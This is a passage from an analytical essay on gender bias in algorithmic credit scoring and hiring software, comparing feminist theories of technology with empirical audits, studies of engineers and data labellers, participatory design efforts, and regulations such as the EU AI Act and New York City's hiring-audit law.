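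Even so, the result fits poorly with a simple reading of situated knowledge. The questionnaire's designers had built the first version from 920 tests in Africa, while the loan officers had visited the Peruvian businesses, yet the scores led to more equal treatment. Haraway could answer that being close to people does not guarantee understanding them, and she did warn against trusting a position for its own sake. But the case shows that a crude questionnaire applied consistently can be fairer than local knowledge.

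Song, Rehman and colleagues (2024), in *Do FinTech Algorithms Reduce Gender Inequality in Banks Loans?*, studied 60 American banks from 2012 to 2022. Women's approval rates rose by 8% after banks adopted credit algorithms, and by more at banks that had been more biased. However, Arraiz and colleagues note that men's approval rates also rose, and that the evidence of a larger rise for women is only suggestive. If both groups gain equally, more women get loans but the gap stays the same.

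People's prejudices can also favour women, as those of the human evaluators did on the micro-lending platform in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*. A neutral model would therefore have reduced women's advantage there.

How a bank uses a score can matter as much as the score itself. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues studied loan officers who treated local and non-local borrowers differently. The disparity shrank substantially when officers started from an algorithm's decision, which they changed only modestly. A credit score given only as advice had no detectable effect on their bias. The study did not concern gender, but it suggests that a bank cannot expect to remove prejudice just by showing its staff a score.

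### Language models as judges and writers of résumés

Language models have made large hiring experiments easier to run, because a researcher can attach different names to the same résumé and ask for a score. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, did this with about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They tested five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and newer models have since replaced all five.

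The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores than other comparable candidates. An, Huang and colleagues estimated that these biases could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. That is small for one applicant but adds up when an employer screens thousands. The result agrees with Rozado's finding that models favour women's names, and conflicts with the preference for men reported in *Who Gets the Callback?*. It also shows why Crenshaw's argument about intersectionality matters in practice, because an auditor who compared only women with men would have found an advantage for women but missed the penalty for Black men.

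Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models*, found a bias that swapping names would not reveal. They first examined about 1.4 million online images and videos, in which women looked younger than men in the same occupations, though American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. The gap in apparent age was widest for high-status, well-paid occupations.

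When asked to write résumés, ChatGPT described women as younger and less experienced than men. When rating résumés, it scored older men highest. A model might therefore favor a woman's name on a finished résumé but describe her as less experienced than a man when drafting one for her. Both results can be true because the experiments gave the models different tasks.

This study fits the feminist frameworks better than most. By comparing the pictures with census data, the researchers could show that the online record misrepresented the workforce rather than just reflecting its inequality. They also tested how the distortion affects people, which gave a small, measured example of the loop Wajcman describes. In an experiment with 459 Americans, those who searched for images of occupations came away with stronger beliefs that women in those jobs were younger, and with hiring preferences to match.

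### Recruiters and applicants respond to the software

Most employers leave the final choice to a person, which should protect applicants only if that person notices when the software is wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates with the help of a simulated AI system, some versions of which were designed to favor one race. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates without the system or with an unbiased version, but with a biased version they chose candidates of the favored race up to 90% of the time. The study did not test gender. Its participants also had no stake in whom they hired, so experienced recruiters might resist the bias more.

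If people follow software, a fair tool can also make their decisions fairer. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci report two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry. In one, they varied whether applicants expected a person or AI to assess them. Women had been less likely than men to finish their applications, but the gap narrowed when applicants expected AI to assess them. A survey suggested that women expected human evaluators to be biased. In the other, human evaluators gave women lower scores than men, but the difference disappeared when they could see the AI's scores.

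In some cases, the two effects together more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci calculate that the software would have to be substantially biased against women to produce less diversity than using no AI. A study limited to bias in the scores would have missed the first effect, because it happened before anyone received a score.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a later kind of system, which conducts the interview itself. A recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. When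 given the choice, 78% chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also about half as likely to report gender discrimination. These reports cover only what applicants noticed, and an unfair question is easier to notice than an unfair score. Still, they are evidence against the idea that people always experience automation as a loss.

### What do the frameworks add to an ordinary audit?

Measured outcomes support two claims that both frameworks make. The first is that design choices change who gets the loan or the job, as the Mexican models and the Peruvian threshold show. The second is that a gender-blind model is not neutral, which the American audit demonstrated with a real lender's data. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that automation always reproduces existing gender inequality. Software narrowed gaps between women and men in Peru and in technology recruitment,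 and several language models have favoured women.

Wajcman never claimed the old pattern was inevitable. But if technofeminism is compatible with women gaining, losing or staying where they are, it cannot predict any of these results. It becomes testable only when a researcher names a mechanism. For example, if women have less of some feature that raises a model's credit scores, but repay just as well without it, a model blind to gender should underestimate their creditworthiness. The American audit supports a prediction of this kind for women, though it did not identify the feature responsible.

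In the lending studies, economists and statisticians found the errors with repayment records and a good test, without needing Wajcman or Haraway. Access to the records mattered more than theory, which may be uncomfortable for researchers who have had to rely on interviews.

The frameworks are more useful for deciding what the records leave out. An audit of applicants does not count the people who never applied. Chen, Doerr and colleagues surveyed 28 countries for *The Fintech Gender Gap* and found that 29% of men and 21% of women used fintech products. Measured differences between countries and between individuals explained about a third of the gap. Over half of the rest came from women's lower willingness to use new financial technology or to switch to a new company if it was cheaper. A technofeminist would ask where that willingness came from, while an economist might simply treat it as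 a preference. For instance, she might ask whether women had less privacy on a shared phone or had been treated badly by lenders before. The survey cannot answer that, but asking it leads to different research.

Auditors also tend to treat repayment as a fact about the borrower, although the lender influences it. Huang (2024), in *Gender Differences in Reactions to Fintech Loan Collection Mechanisms*, reports an experiment in which a fintech platform sent randomly chosen text messages to 17,545 borrowers. Reminders reduced late payment. Women responded more to messages that applied social pressure, and men to messages about money. A lender that relies on social pressure will therefore tend to record better repayment by women than a lender that offers discounts for paying on time. A model trained on those records will reflect the lender's collection methods as well as women's behavior. Haraway's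 advice to describe the instrument applies here, because an auditor who does not know which messages the lender sent cannot tell what the repayment data measure.

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) object that most fairness techniques depend on demographic data and often leave out broader questions of governance and politics. The availability of these data is also political, because American lawmakers barred lenders from asking about gender. Coots and colleagues could audit the platform only because it guessed gender from first names. This method excludes anyone who is neither a woman nor a man and may misclassify people with unfamiliar names.

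## Does it matter who builds the system?

Critics of AI often say that algorithms reflect their creators, and Smith uses almost those words as a heading in the paper on her interviews with lenders. The slogan covers at least three claims. The first is that the builders' identity matters, so a system built by men or white people will work differently from one built by other people. The second is that professional culture matters, because engineers build what their training and workplaces have taught them to build, whoever they are. The third is that a system reflects the goals of the employer and its investors.

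Suppose a lender replaces its male engineers with women who took the same courses, and tells them to maximise profit using the same data. Different people may get loans if the engineers' identity matters, but the lender's decisions will stay the same if only culture and goals matter. In that case, the invented lender with 1,400 applicants would still approve men at twice the rate of women.

In practice the three overlap. Investors choose which founders to fund, and according to a figure Smith cites, only 1.5% of fintechs were founded solely by women. A profession made up mostly of men may also develop habits that suit men.

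### Which claim do Wajcman, Haraway and Smith make?

Some sentences in *TechnoFeminism* sound like the claim about identity. Wajcman writes that women's under-representation in technical work "profoundly affects how the world is made", and that women need to be in the "engine-rooms" of production. But her explanation is mostly about culture. She describes the admired figure in computing as a young white man who enjoys working sixteen-hour days. Women who join must give up part of what people regard as feminine, while men make no equivalent sacrifice. She wants women to take part "on their own terms, and not as surrogate men".

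If women have to adapt to this culture to get in, hiring a few of them may change little. Wajcman expects the link between engineering and masculinity to weaken as the number of women grows. But by her own figures, women's share of American jobs in information technology, electronics and communications fell from 37% in 1993 to 28% at the start of the 21st century.

The claim about identity fits Haraway's theory badly, because she denies that identity guarantees insight. The claim about culture fits her interest in instruments and training, and the claim about goals fits her question about what people are looking for.

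Smith's interviews also support the claims about culture and goals. Lenders on three continents shared a faith that machines are objective. Megan, in California, said her company's approvals depended partly on how long it was willing to wait for a customer to become profitable. Smith's idea of situated priorities covers both culture and goals. She could not test the claim about identity, because only one of the women she interviewed worked in data science.

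Smith also observes that gender gaps in borrowing varied more between countries than between companies. One company lent in three countries, and the share of women among its borrowers was different in each, so differences in who built the system are unlikely to explain the variation. The company's staff could still have affected the size of the gap in all three.

### Four hundred engineers and one assignment

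The most direct test of the claim about identity is to give many engineers the same task and compare the results. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this with about 400 people. Roughly four in five did the task as graded homework for a machine-learning course at a large research university, and the others were freelancers. Each had to write a program that predicted people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information found in a job application. The scores came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers, unlike an employer, knew everyone's actual score.

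The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- One group got representative training data.
- Another got training data with a realistic skew.
- A third got the skewed data and a reminder that it might be biased.
- The last got the skewed data, the reminder and a short guide to correcting skewed samples.

*Biased Programmers?* (2019), Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's registered plan for the experiment, specifies that the skew would be against women. The researchers also randomly varied the accuracy students needed to pass and the extra credit for doing better. All the engineers then made predictions for the same 20,000 people, about 8.2 million predictions in total. To look for discrimination, the researchers changed only the gender on an application and checked whether the prediction changed.

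Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased data. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But engineers' errors resembled those of others in their demographic group, especially those of the same gender. If one man's program got somebody's score wrong, another man's program was more likely than a woman's to be wrong in the same way.

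About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with representative data worked longer and responded more to the rewards, which gives some support to the claim about goals. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it. As a group, the engineers given the guide did worse than those who got only the reminder.

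This is good evidence against the idea that women automatically write fairer code, but it does not rule out smaller differences. About 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The engineers also did not choose what to predict or whose records to collect. Technofeminists would expect the makers' experience to matter most in those choices. In a company somebody has to make them, so biased data can sometimes result from people's biases.

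The result is easy to misread. VentureBeat misinterpreted the experiment's findings and had to correct both the headline and the text of its story.

### Do people label data differently?

Lenders train their models mostly on payment records. Developers of hiring tools and language models also use people's judgements, such as whether a sentence is sexist, so the labellers' backgrounds could affect the product.

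*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed labels for 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish. Six people had judged whether each tweet was sexist. Their labels did not differ significantly between women and men, but varied more with ethnicity and region. Compared with white labellers, Latino labellers had about half the odds of calling a tweet sexist, and Black labellers had 5.5 times the odds. Labellers in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe.

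In this kind of model, the effects multiply. The estimated odds for a Black labeller in Europe are 5.5 times those for a white labeller in Europe, while the odds for a Black labeller in Africa are about a third of those for the same white labeller (5.5 × 0.06 = 0.33). The estimates are rough, because about 650 labellers fell into 56 combinations of characteristics. But they don't support the idea of a single Black viewpoint on sexism, or a single female one.

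Mohammadi and colleagues say that demographic factors account for 8% of the variation in labels, but their figures imply that 8% is the share due to random error. They report a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between individual labellers and 0.30 between languages. Models of this type normally also assume a fixed variance of 3.29 for random error, which is 8% of the resulting total of 42.85. Individual labellers account for 13%, even after the model has allowed for their gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, so people with the same background often disagreed.

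How much background matters also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared five sets of labels. Age was strongly related to ratings of toxic comments and race to ratings of politeness, but demographics had little relation to judgements about safety. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such research, warns against using group averages to predict what an individual will say.

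Developers often lack the information to check any of this. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half do not report who the labellers were. Many also settle disagreements by majority vote. If two of six people call a tweet sexist, the dataset may record only that it isn't. Haraway's demand that people say where they are looking from has a practical use here, because later users cannot find out who those two people were unless someone recorded it.

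Region and company may also affect the finished models. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked popular language models to describe political figures in six languages. The models' moral assessments differed between parts of the world, and also among American models. This fits the claims about culture and goals better than the claim about identity. But the same model also gave different assessments in different languages, so the text it learned from probably mattered too.

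### Who works in AI?

Most current figures on women in AI come from the networking site LinkedIn, and they differ partly because they cover different groups. WomenTech Network gives women's share of American AI professionals on the site, while Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports their share of new hires. Carrier Management (2026) and HCAMag's *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom* report on companies in 27 countries.

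| Group | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Data annotators hired, United States | About 50% |
| AI professionals, United States, 2025 | 34% |
| AI jobs at companies outside the AI industry, 27 countries | 31% |
| AI jobs at AI companies, 27 countries | 27% |
| People hired for AI jobs, United States, 2025 | 26% |
| "Members of technical staff" hired, United States, 2025 | 18% |
| Top executives at AI companies, 27 countries | 13% |

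"Member of technical staff" is a common title in AI laboratories for people who do research and engineering. Its median advertised pay is $223,000, compared with $51,000 for data annotators. Women's share is highest in data annotation, which pays much less and probably gives workers little say over design. Cockburn and Ormrod found something similar at the microwave factory, where women assembled the ovens that men had designed.

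The World Economic Forum (2018) had already reported this division, with women who had AI skills more often using and applying AI, and men more often developing it. Wajcman, Erin Young and Laila Sprejer described a similar pattern in 2021 in work at the Alan Turing Institute. The gender gap in AI skills has narrowed in 74 of 75 economies since 2018, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). Hiring has not kept pace, at least in the United States, where women got half of the non-AI jobs in 2025 but only 26% of the AI jobs. If the figures for hires and existing staff count the same kinds of job, and women leave at the same rate as men, women's share of the American AI workforce will fall.

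### Would hiring more women make the systems fairer?

Sarah Steinberg of LinkedIn told Carrier Management that the AI economy could take shape without the "perspectives and talent of half the workforce". A UN Women official quoted in Deccan Herald's *'Only 30% AI professionals women, 16% hold research roles'* (2026) went further, saying that women's under-representation was creating systemic bias in AI.

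One objection is that this treats each woman as a representative of all women. Neither Wajcman nor Haraway thinks women share a fixed viewpoint, and the labelling studies suggest they are right. A female engineer in San Francisco may know no more than her male colleagues about how a market trader in Nairobi gets paid. If the company expects her to speak for the trader anyway, it may see no need to ask the trader. It may also make her responsible for fairness without giving her the authority to change anything.

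A better argument for mixed teams relies on the finding that men tend to make similar errors. Suppose two engineers' predictions are each typically wrong by 10 points. If the correlation between their errors is r, the typical error of their average prediction is:

10 × √((1 + r)/2)

If two people's errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error only to 9.5 points. If their errors are unrelated, it falls to 7.1. Pairing a man with a woman can therefore improve accuracy even if she is no more accurate than he is and has no special insight into women's lives.

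Averaging engineers' predictions cancels out errors only when those errors differ. If two engineers underestimate women's scores by 5 points because they used the same skewed data, their average will also be 5 points too low. Mixed teams could therefore make a system more accurate overall and leave it just as unfair to women. The engineers in the experiment never worked together; Cowgill and colleagues combined their predictions afterwards. In a company that builds one model, a woman whose suggestions nobody follows has no effect on its predictions.

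In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 27 pairs of software students to work together to rank possible features of a loan-approval system. They compared the pairs by sexual orientation rather than gender. The researchers considered eight of the features fair, eight risky, such as extra scrutiny for applicants from poor neighbourhoods, and eight neutral.

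| Average number of features per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Total of the two | 6.92 | 6.50 |

The title claims more than these results can support. The pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected more risky features but gave fewer fair ones top priority, so they may simply have been stricter. Both kinds of pair gave top priority to about one and a half risky features. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and the researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after seeing which characteristics divided the pairs fairly evenly.

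People who build AI systems often say that diversity helps. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) studied four teams at a company in Brazil and Portugal, whose members credited diversity with helping them notice bias and question one another's assumptions. The study reports how members experienced the work and did not measure the software. Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) said that diversity goes beyond demographics and that similar professional experience within a team is also a warning sign. The developers in Van den Broek's study had meant to exclude hiring experts but found they needed them, an example of what a different professional background can add.

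Wajcman also argues for hiring more women because technical jobs are among the best in the economy, and women who are shut out of them lose money and independence. Shutting them out would be unfair even if women and men wrote identical code, so employers have a reason to hire women without expecting them to represent anyone but themselves.

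## What would designers, auditors and lawmakers do differently?

Researchers who draw on Haraway and feminist design theory have proposed changes to how people design, sell and check hiring software, and a few have tried them out. An employer can hire more women without making any of these changes. Lawmakers have mostly instead forbidden firms to use gender or required them to count who gets through screening.

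### Located accountability

Suchman (2002), in *Located accountabilities in technology production*, turned Haraway's essay into advice for people who develop computer systems. An anthropologist who had spent twenty years inside a multinational company, Suchman criticises two habits she saw in the industry. In what she calls "design from nowhere", anonymous designers deliver solutions to equally anonymous users, which suits companies that want to ship the same product everywhere. In "detached intimacy", developers are deeply involved with their colleagues and employer but cut off from outsiders who might seriously challenge their work. Many of the lenders Smith interviewed may have been in this position, since they shared a belief that machine learning is objective and hardly any described testing it.

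Suchman's alternative is located accountability. Developers would trace the network of people, including those in other countries, whose work keeps a system running. They would ask how the line between its builders and its users came about, and what they themselves do to maintain it. Then they would take responsibility for their own part. Suchman does not expect them to control the whole network, and thinks the control they believe they have is an illusion.

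Designers would go to where people use the system. Suchman's model was a group of Scandinavian developers who had been doing this for about twenty years. They held that design continues after delivery, because the people who adopt a system have to adjust it, repair it and fit it into their work. A loan officer who keeps a private list of customers whose scores are wrong is doing some of the design, even if nobody at the software company knows about the list.

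Such visits cost money. When the invented lender with 1,400 applicants added phone sharing to its model, its profit rose by $29, or about two cents per applicant. If the lender had learned about phone sharing from fieldwork that cost $50,000, it would have needed about 2.4 million applications to recover the cost. A company the size of Branch or Tala might manage that, but a small lender would need a grant or a patient investor.

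### Feminist concepts in a design workshop

Claude Draude, Goda Klumbytė and two colleagues made a related proposal in *Situated algorithms* (2020). They treat bias as a problem of the whole social and technical system, so correcting the model may not be enough. Designers then have to decide where the system ends. For a lending app, the system could include only the model, or also the phones the app runs on, the reminders sent to late payers and the household that shares the money. Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude build on this idea in *Explaining the ghosts* (2023) and say that the boundary will depend on the case. That is sensible, but it doesn't help a team with three weeks and a fixed budget decide what to leave out.

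In 2021 Klumbytė, Draude and Alex Taylor tried to teach this way of thinking in a series of workshops. Each day, participants heard an introduction to one concept and then used it in exercises to design an imaginary machine-learning system (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023, *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design*).

- Situating, from Haraway, meant asking what position they designed from and to which communities they felt accountable.
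- Figuring meant working with a figure, such as Haraway's cyborg, that brings out the assumptions and power relations behind a technology.
- Diffraction, from Karen Barad, meant reading one field's ideas through another's. Participants used it to examine how a system and its surroundings affect each other.
- Critical fabulation, from the historian Saidiya Hartman, meant telling the story from viewpoints that the records leave out. Hartman developed it to write about enslaved people whose voices are missing from the archives.

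In one mapping exercise, human–computer interaction practitioners examined PredPol, software that predicts where crime will happen. They marked what the system built up, disrupted or interfered with in society.

The organisers' impression was that participants examined their own disciplines, considered more perspectives and moved from talking about fairness to talking about justice. The 2023 account includes no measure of what participants did afterwards, and nobody had to launch the imaginary systems or defend their cost to a manager. An experiment by Cowgill and colleagues also gives some reason for doubt, because reminding engineers about biased data made their predictions less erratic but did little to reduce bias.

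A developer who writes "I am a white man who lives in California" in a position statement gives borrowers no information they can use. "We tested this model only on people who do not share a phone" would be more useful, because an auditor can check it and a lender in Kenya can act on it.

Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023), in *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, extend the approach to explainable AI, the field that tries to make a model's decisions understandable. They want explanations to give people "response-ability", the capacity to judge a system critically and respond to it. Telling a woman that she was refused a loan because her "risk score was 612" would not give her this capacity. If she were told that the lender counts only income shown on a payslip, she could offer her stall receipts as proof of income.

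They ask whether their approach could ever become a fixed method or suit a for-profit company, and they prefer designing for each case to designing for scale. This is a serious problem for small loans. The invented lender spends $3 to run a $40 loan, and any added cost per borrower makes informal workers less attractive customers. Careful local design could therefore exclude the women it was supposed to help, unless somebody subsidises it.

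### A toolkit that activists changed

The best-documented attempt to involve outsiders took place in Seattle and dealt with government surveillance. A 2017 city ordinance required officials to publish a list of surveillance technologies and reports on their effects. The researchers had found earlier that the staff who carried out the ordinance did not consider any of these technologies algorithmic, although several used machine learning to read text or recognise faces.

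In *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, Katell, Young and colleagues (2019) describe the tools they designed: a flowchart for recognising an algorithmic system, a list of questions to ask about it and a web demonstration of facial recognition. The contributors included university researchers and someone from the ACLU of Washington, a civil rights organisation, according to its *Our Team*. The partners changed the project considerably during 2019.

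| Month | What the partners told the researchers | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| February | They wanted to take part throughout, and not only in panels near the end | Made the whole project participatory |
| June | They needed support for their own organising | Wrote for activists instead of policymakers |
| July | The first drafts were too technical | Added questions about use, such as whether operators learn how accurate the system is |
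| August | Panels of people from communities that surveillance had harmed found the toolkit hard to use | Shortened it and concentrated on harm |

The data scientists who advised the project wanted exact descriptions of techniques such as clustering and classification, but this language easily overwhelmed community members. The researchers had to keep revising the text to satisfy both groups. This is an example of the incomplete translation Haraway wrote about.

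The toolkit separates technical failures, which are mistakes such as matching a face to the wrong person, from social failures, which are harms a system can do while working correctly. Lending software can also fail socially. A model trained to maximise profit could correctly identify people who pay late, run up charges and always settle in the end, and the lender could then target them.

Katell et al. (2020) drew three lessons in *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*. Many useful interventions are not technical. Community groups get more from material about their own city than from generic material. People who describe the harm as "bias" tend to conclude that better data will fix it, when perhaps they should ask whether anyone ought to use the technology at all.

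The third lesson is more persuasive for facial recognition than for credit. A city can do without facial recognition, but a bank that abandons scoring still has to choose its borrowers. In Peru the alternative was loan officers, and women did worse with them. Better models also helped women in the American and Mexican studies. It is still worth asking whether lenders should do without particular features, such as access to an applicant's contacts.

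The timeline shows that the partners had real influence over the toolkit, which is more than many consultations achieve, but not that a city made a different decision because an activist used the toolkit. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or answer a survey about a system take part in building it, but they can't necessarily change anything. One way to detect token consultation is to ask what the company would have done if the participants had said no.

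It also matters who is consulted. The researchers reached people largely through a coalition the civil rights organisation had already assembled, which was quick and gave them experienced partners. A lender that copied this method might approach an association of market traders. Its chair may own three stalls and have a bank account, and she could speak for the members without knowing why the poorest women among them never apply. The lender would need to look for those women separately and pay them for a day away from their stalls.

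### Seven questions for hiring software

For hiring, Yarger and colleagues recommend feminist design thinking, based on Sasha Costanza-Chock's work on design justice. While designing, a team asks who gets to design, for whom or with whom, what values the designers build in, how they frame the problem, where the work happens, who owns and profits from the result, and what stories people tell about it.

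The question about framing would have been useful early at MultiCo, the multinational that tested applicants with games. HR had asked how to find more people like 40 top performers. A team could instead have asked what the trainees would need to do, as in a job analysis. Asking who designs would have led the team to the applicants, some of whom knew how to cheat at the games.

The questions can be answered in different ways, however. Yarger and colleagues consider software that hides names a good example of design justice, while Drage and Mackereth, who also use feminist theory, distrust it. The question about ownership is meant to lead towards community control of design, but Yarger and colleagues apply it mainly to employers, who can avoid complaints and lawsuits if applicants think the process is fair. A vendor could therefore answer all seven questions without giving up any control, so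 an employer would do better to write down, before it starts using the tool, which result would make it stop.

### Smith's two tests for a fair lender

Smith proposes that lenders judge fairness by both process and outcome. As part of the process, the people a lending system affects would help define fairness for it. Her precedent is the American system for allocating donated kidneys, where patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials debated the rules. Kidney allocation is a special case, though, because no company earned more by choosing one rule over another. Smith recognises that deliberation takes time and may produce answers that reduce profit. She suggests that non-profit organisations could run the deliberation or even build the models.

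When assessing outcomes, lenders should ask whether their systems reduce historical exclusion or reproduce it. Smith wants them to identify the features that most affect who gets a loan and remove those that reflect inequality more than ability to repay, such as formal employment for very small loans. She also recommends more flexible repayment schedules, access on basic phones, internal and external audits, and "model cards", short documents stating how a firm defines and measures fairness.

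Suppose the invented lender stops using formal employment to assess applicants, has no other information about them and does not use the size of the loan they want as a substitute. It can no longer tell them apart, so it approves everyone, because the average profit per applicant is still positive at ($1,050 − $444) ÷ 1,400, or $0.43. Women's approval rate rises from 30% to 100% and men's from 60% to 100%. Of the 680 extra borrowers, 626 repay and 54 default, and the lender's profit falls from $1,050 to $606.

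By Smith's outcome test this is a clear improvement, but it costs the lender money and leaves 54 people with a debt they could not repay. Smith wants borrowers to help answer questions such as whether that is acceptable.

Smith admits that her two tests, one for the process and one for the outcome, can conflict. A community might decide that the fairest lender makes the most loans, even if most of them go to men. Suppose reaching women costs more, so that a lender can afford either 600 loans, 480 of them to men, or 500 loans divided equally. If borrowers meet and choose the 600 loans, the process meets Smith's standard of fairness but the outcome doesn't. She wants to keep the two aims in "productive tension", with equity as the standard for judging the result.

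In effect, equity takes priority when the two conflict, and the community decides only within limits that someone else has set. That can be defended, since constitutions also limit what majorities may do to minorities, but Smith's proposal doesn't specify who sets the limits or who enforces them, as a constitution does. The women at the meeting may also have voted for the 600 loans, perhaps because they expected their households to benefit. A researcher who overrules them in the name of women's interests is doing what Haraway warned against.

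### Laws that forbid using gender

Lawmakers have usually tried to protect women by keeping gender out of the decision, as lending law does in India, Kenya, the United States and the European Union. American employment law bans discrimination in general and, since 1991, has also specifically forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by sex.

These rules prevent a manager from marking women down, but they also rule out some of the remedies that worked best in research. Separate models for women and men helped Mexican women get credit cards, but would be very hard to defend in the United States. Simulations and the audit by Coots and colleagues suggest that leaving gender out of a model can hurt women there.

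If lawmakers lifted the ban on using gender, some lenders would use it to correct mistaken estimates of women's risk, and others would use it to charge women more because women shop around less. Feminist theory does not imply that lawmakers should lift the ban. A narrower reform would let firms use gender to test and correct a model but still forbid its use in decisions about individuals. Someone would have to check that firms kept testing and correction separate from those decisions.

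### Laws about unequal effects

A rule can be neutral in its wording and still exclude more women than men, which American lawyers call disparate impact. In employment, the statute itself lets people sue over it, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. In credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention unequal effects, so such claims have depended on regulations and on how courts and agencies read the law.

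Federal support for disparate-impact claims has weakened. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give these cases low priority, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to state in its rules that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover them. States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, after the attorney general accused it of failing to test its model for unequal effects. The disputed features included the average default rate at an applicant's college, which gave little information about the applicant and could stand in for race.

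The EU's AI Act regulates the system before anyone complains. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders that use credit-scoring software must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to affect. Some of this fits Suchman's view, since both the builder and the user must document their part. But the Act sets no measure of fairness that a system must meet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

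New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is more specific and much narrower. Before using certain automated hiring tools, an employer must have had the tool independently audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 30 of 200 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's ratio is 0.75.

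Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not oblige the employer to change anything. Auditors must also report results for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, in line with Crenshaw's argument, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If 20 of those 1,200 applicants were Black women, the audit could omit them. Because the ratio compares only selection rates, it cannot show whether the tool underestimates how well women would do the job.

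Few employers have published audits or notices under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright, Nathan Matias and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* (2024) that of 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The others may have been complying, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide whether their tools do. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

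### Testing without the data

To test for unequal effects, a firm needs to know which applicants are women. American mortgage lenders must ask applicants their sex. The credit rules bar most other consumer lenders from asking, except in a "self-test" of their own compliance. Employers commonly ask applicants their gender in an optional question and don't show recruiters the answers. European law includes ethnic origin, but not sex, among the categories of personal data it protects most strictly. The AI Act lets providers use data in these categories to find and correct bias under tight conditions.

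The law blocks these tests less completely than lenders sometimes suggest. A lender may still prefer not to know, because a test that finds a problem creates a record of it. American rules try to address this by letting lenders withhold the results of some self-tests from regulators and opponents in court, provided they correct any likely violation.

The other option is to guess gender from first names, as the platform that Coots and colleagues audited did. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender approves 60% of women and 70% of men, half the applicants are women, and 90% of the guesses are right among both approved and rejected applicants. The approval rate will be 61% for people labelled as women and 69% for those labelled as men, so a ten-point gap will look like eight points. New York does not accept guesses in its hiring audits, which avoids this error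 but leaves out everyone who declined to answer.

### Who answers for a vendor's software?

An employer that buys a hiring tool can say that the vendor built it, and the vendor can say that the employer made the decision. Suchman criticized design from nowhere because it leaves nobody able to say where responsibility lies. Courts have begun to deal with this problem. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a bureau cannot always describe its score as mere advice.

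The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and had been rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated some of their applicant screening to it. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

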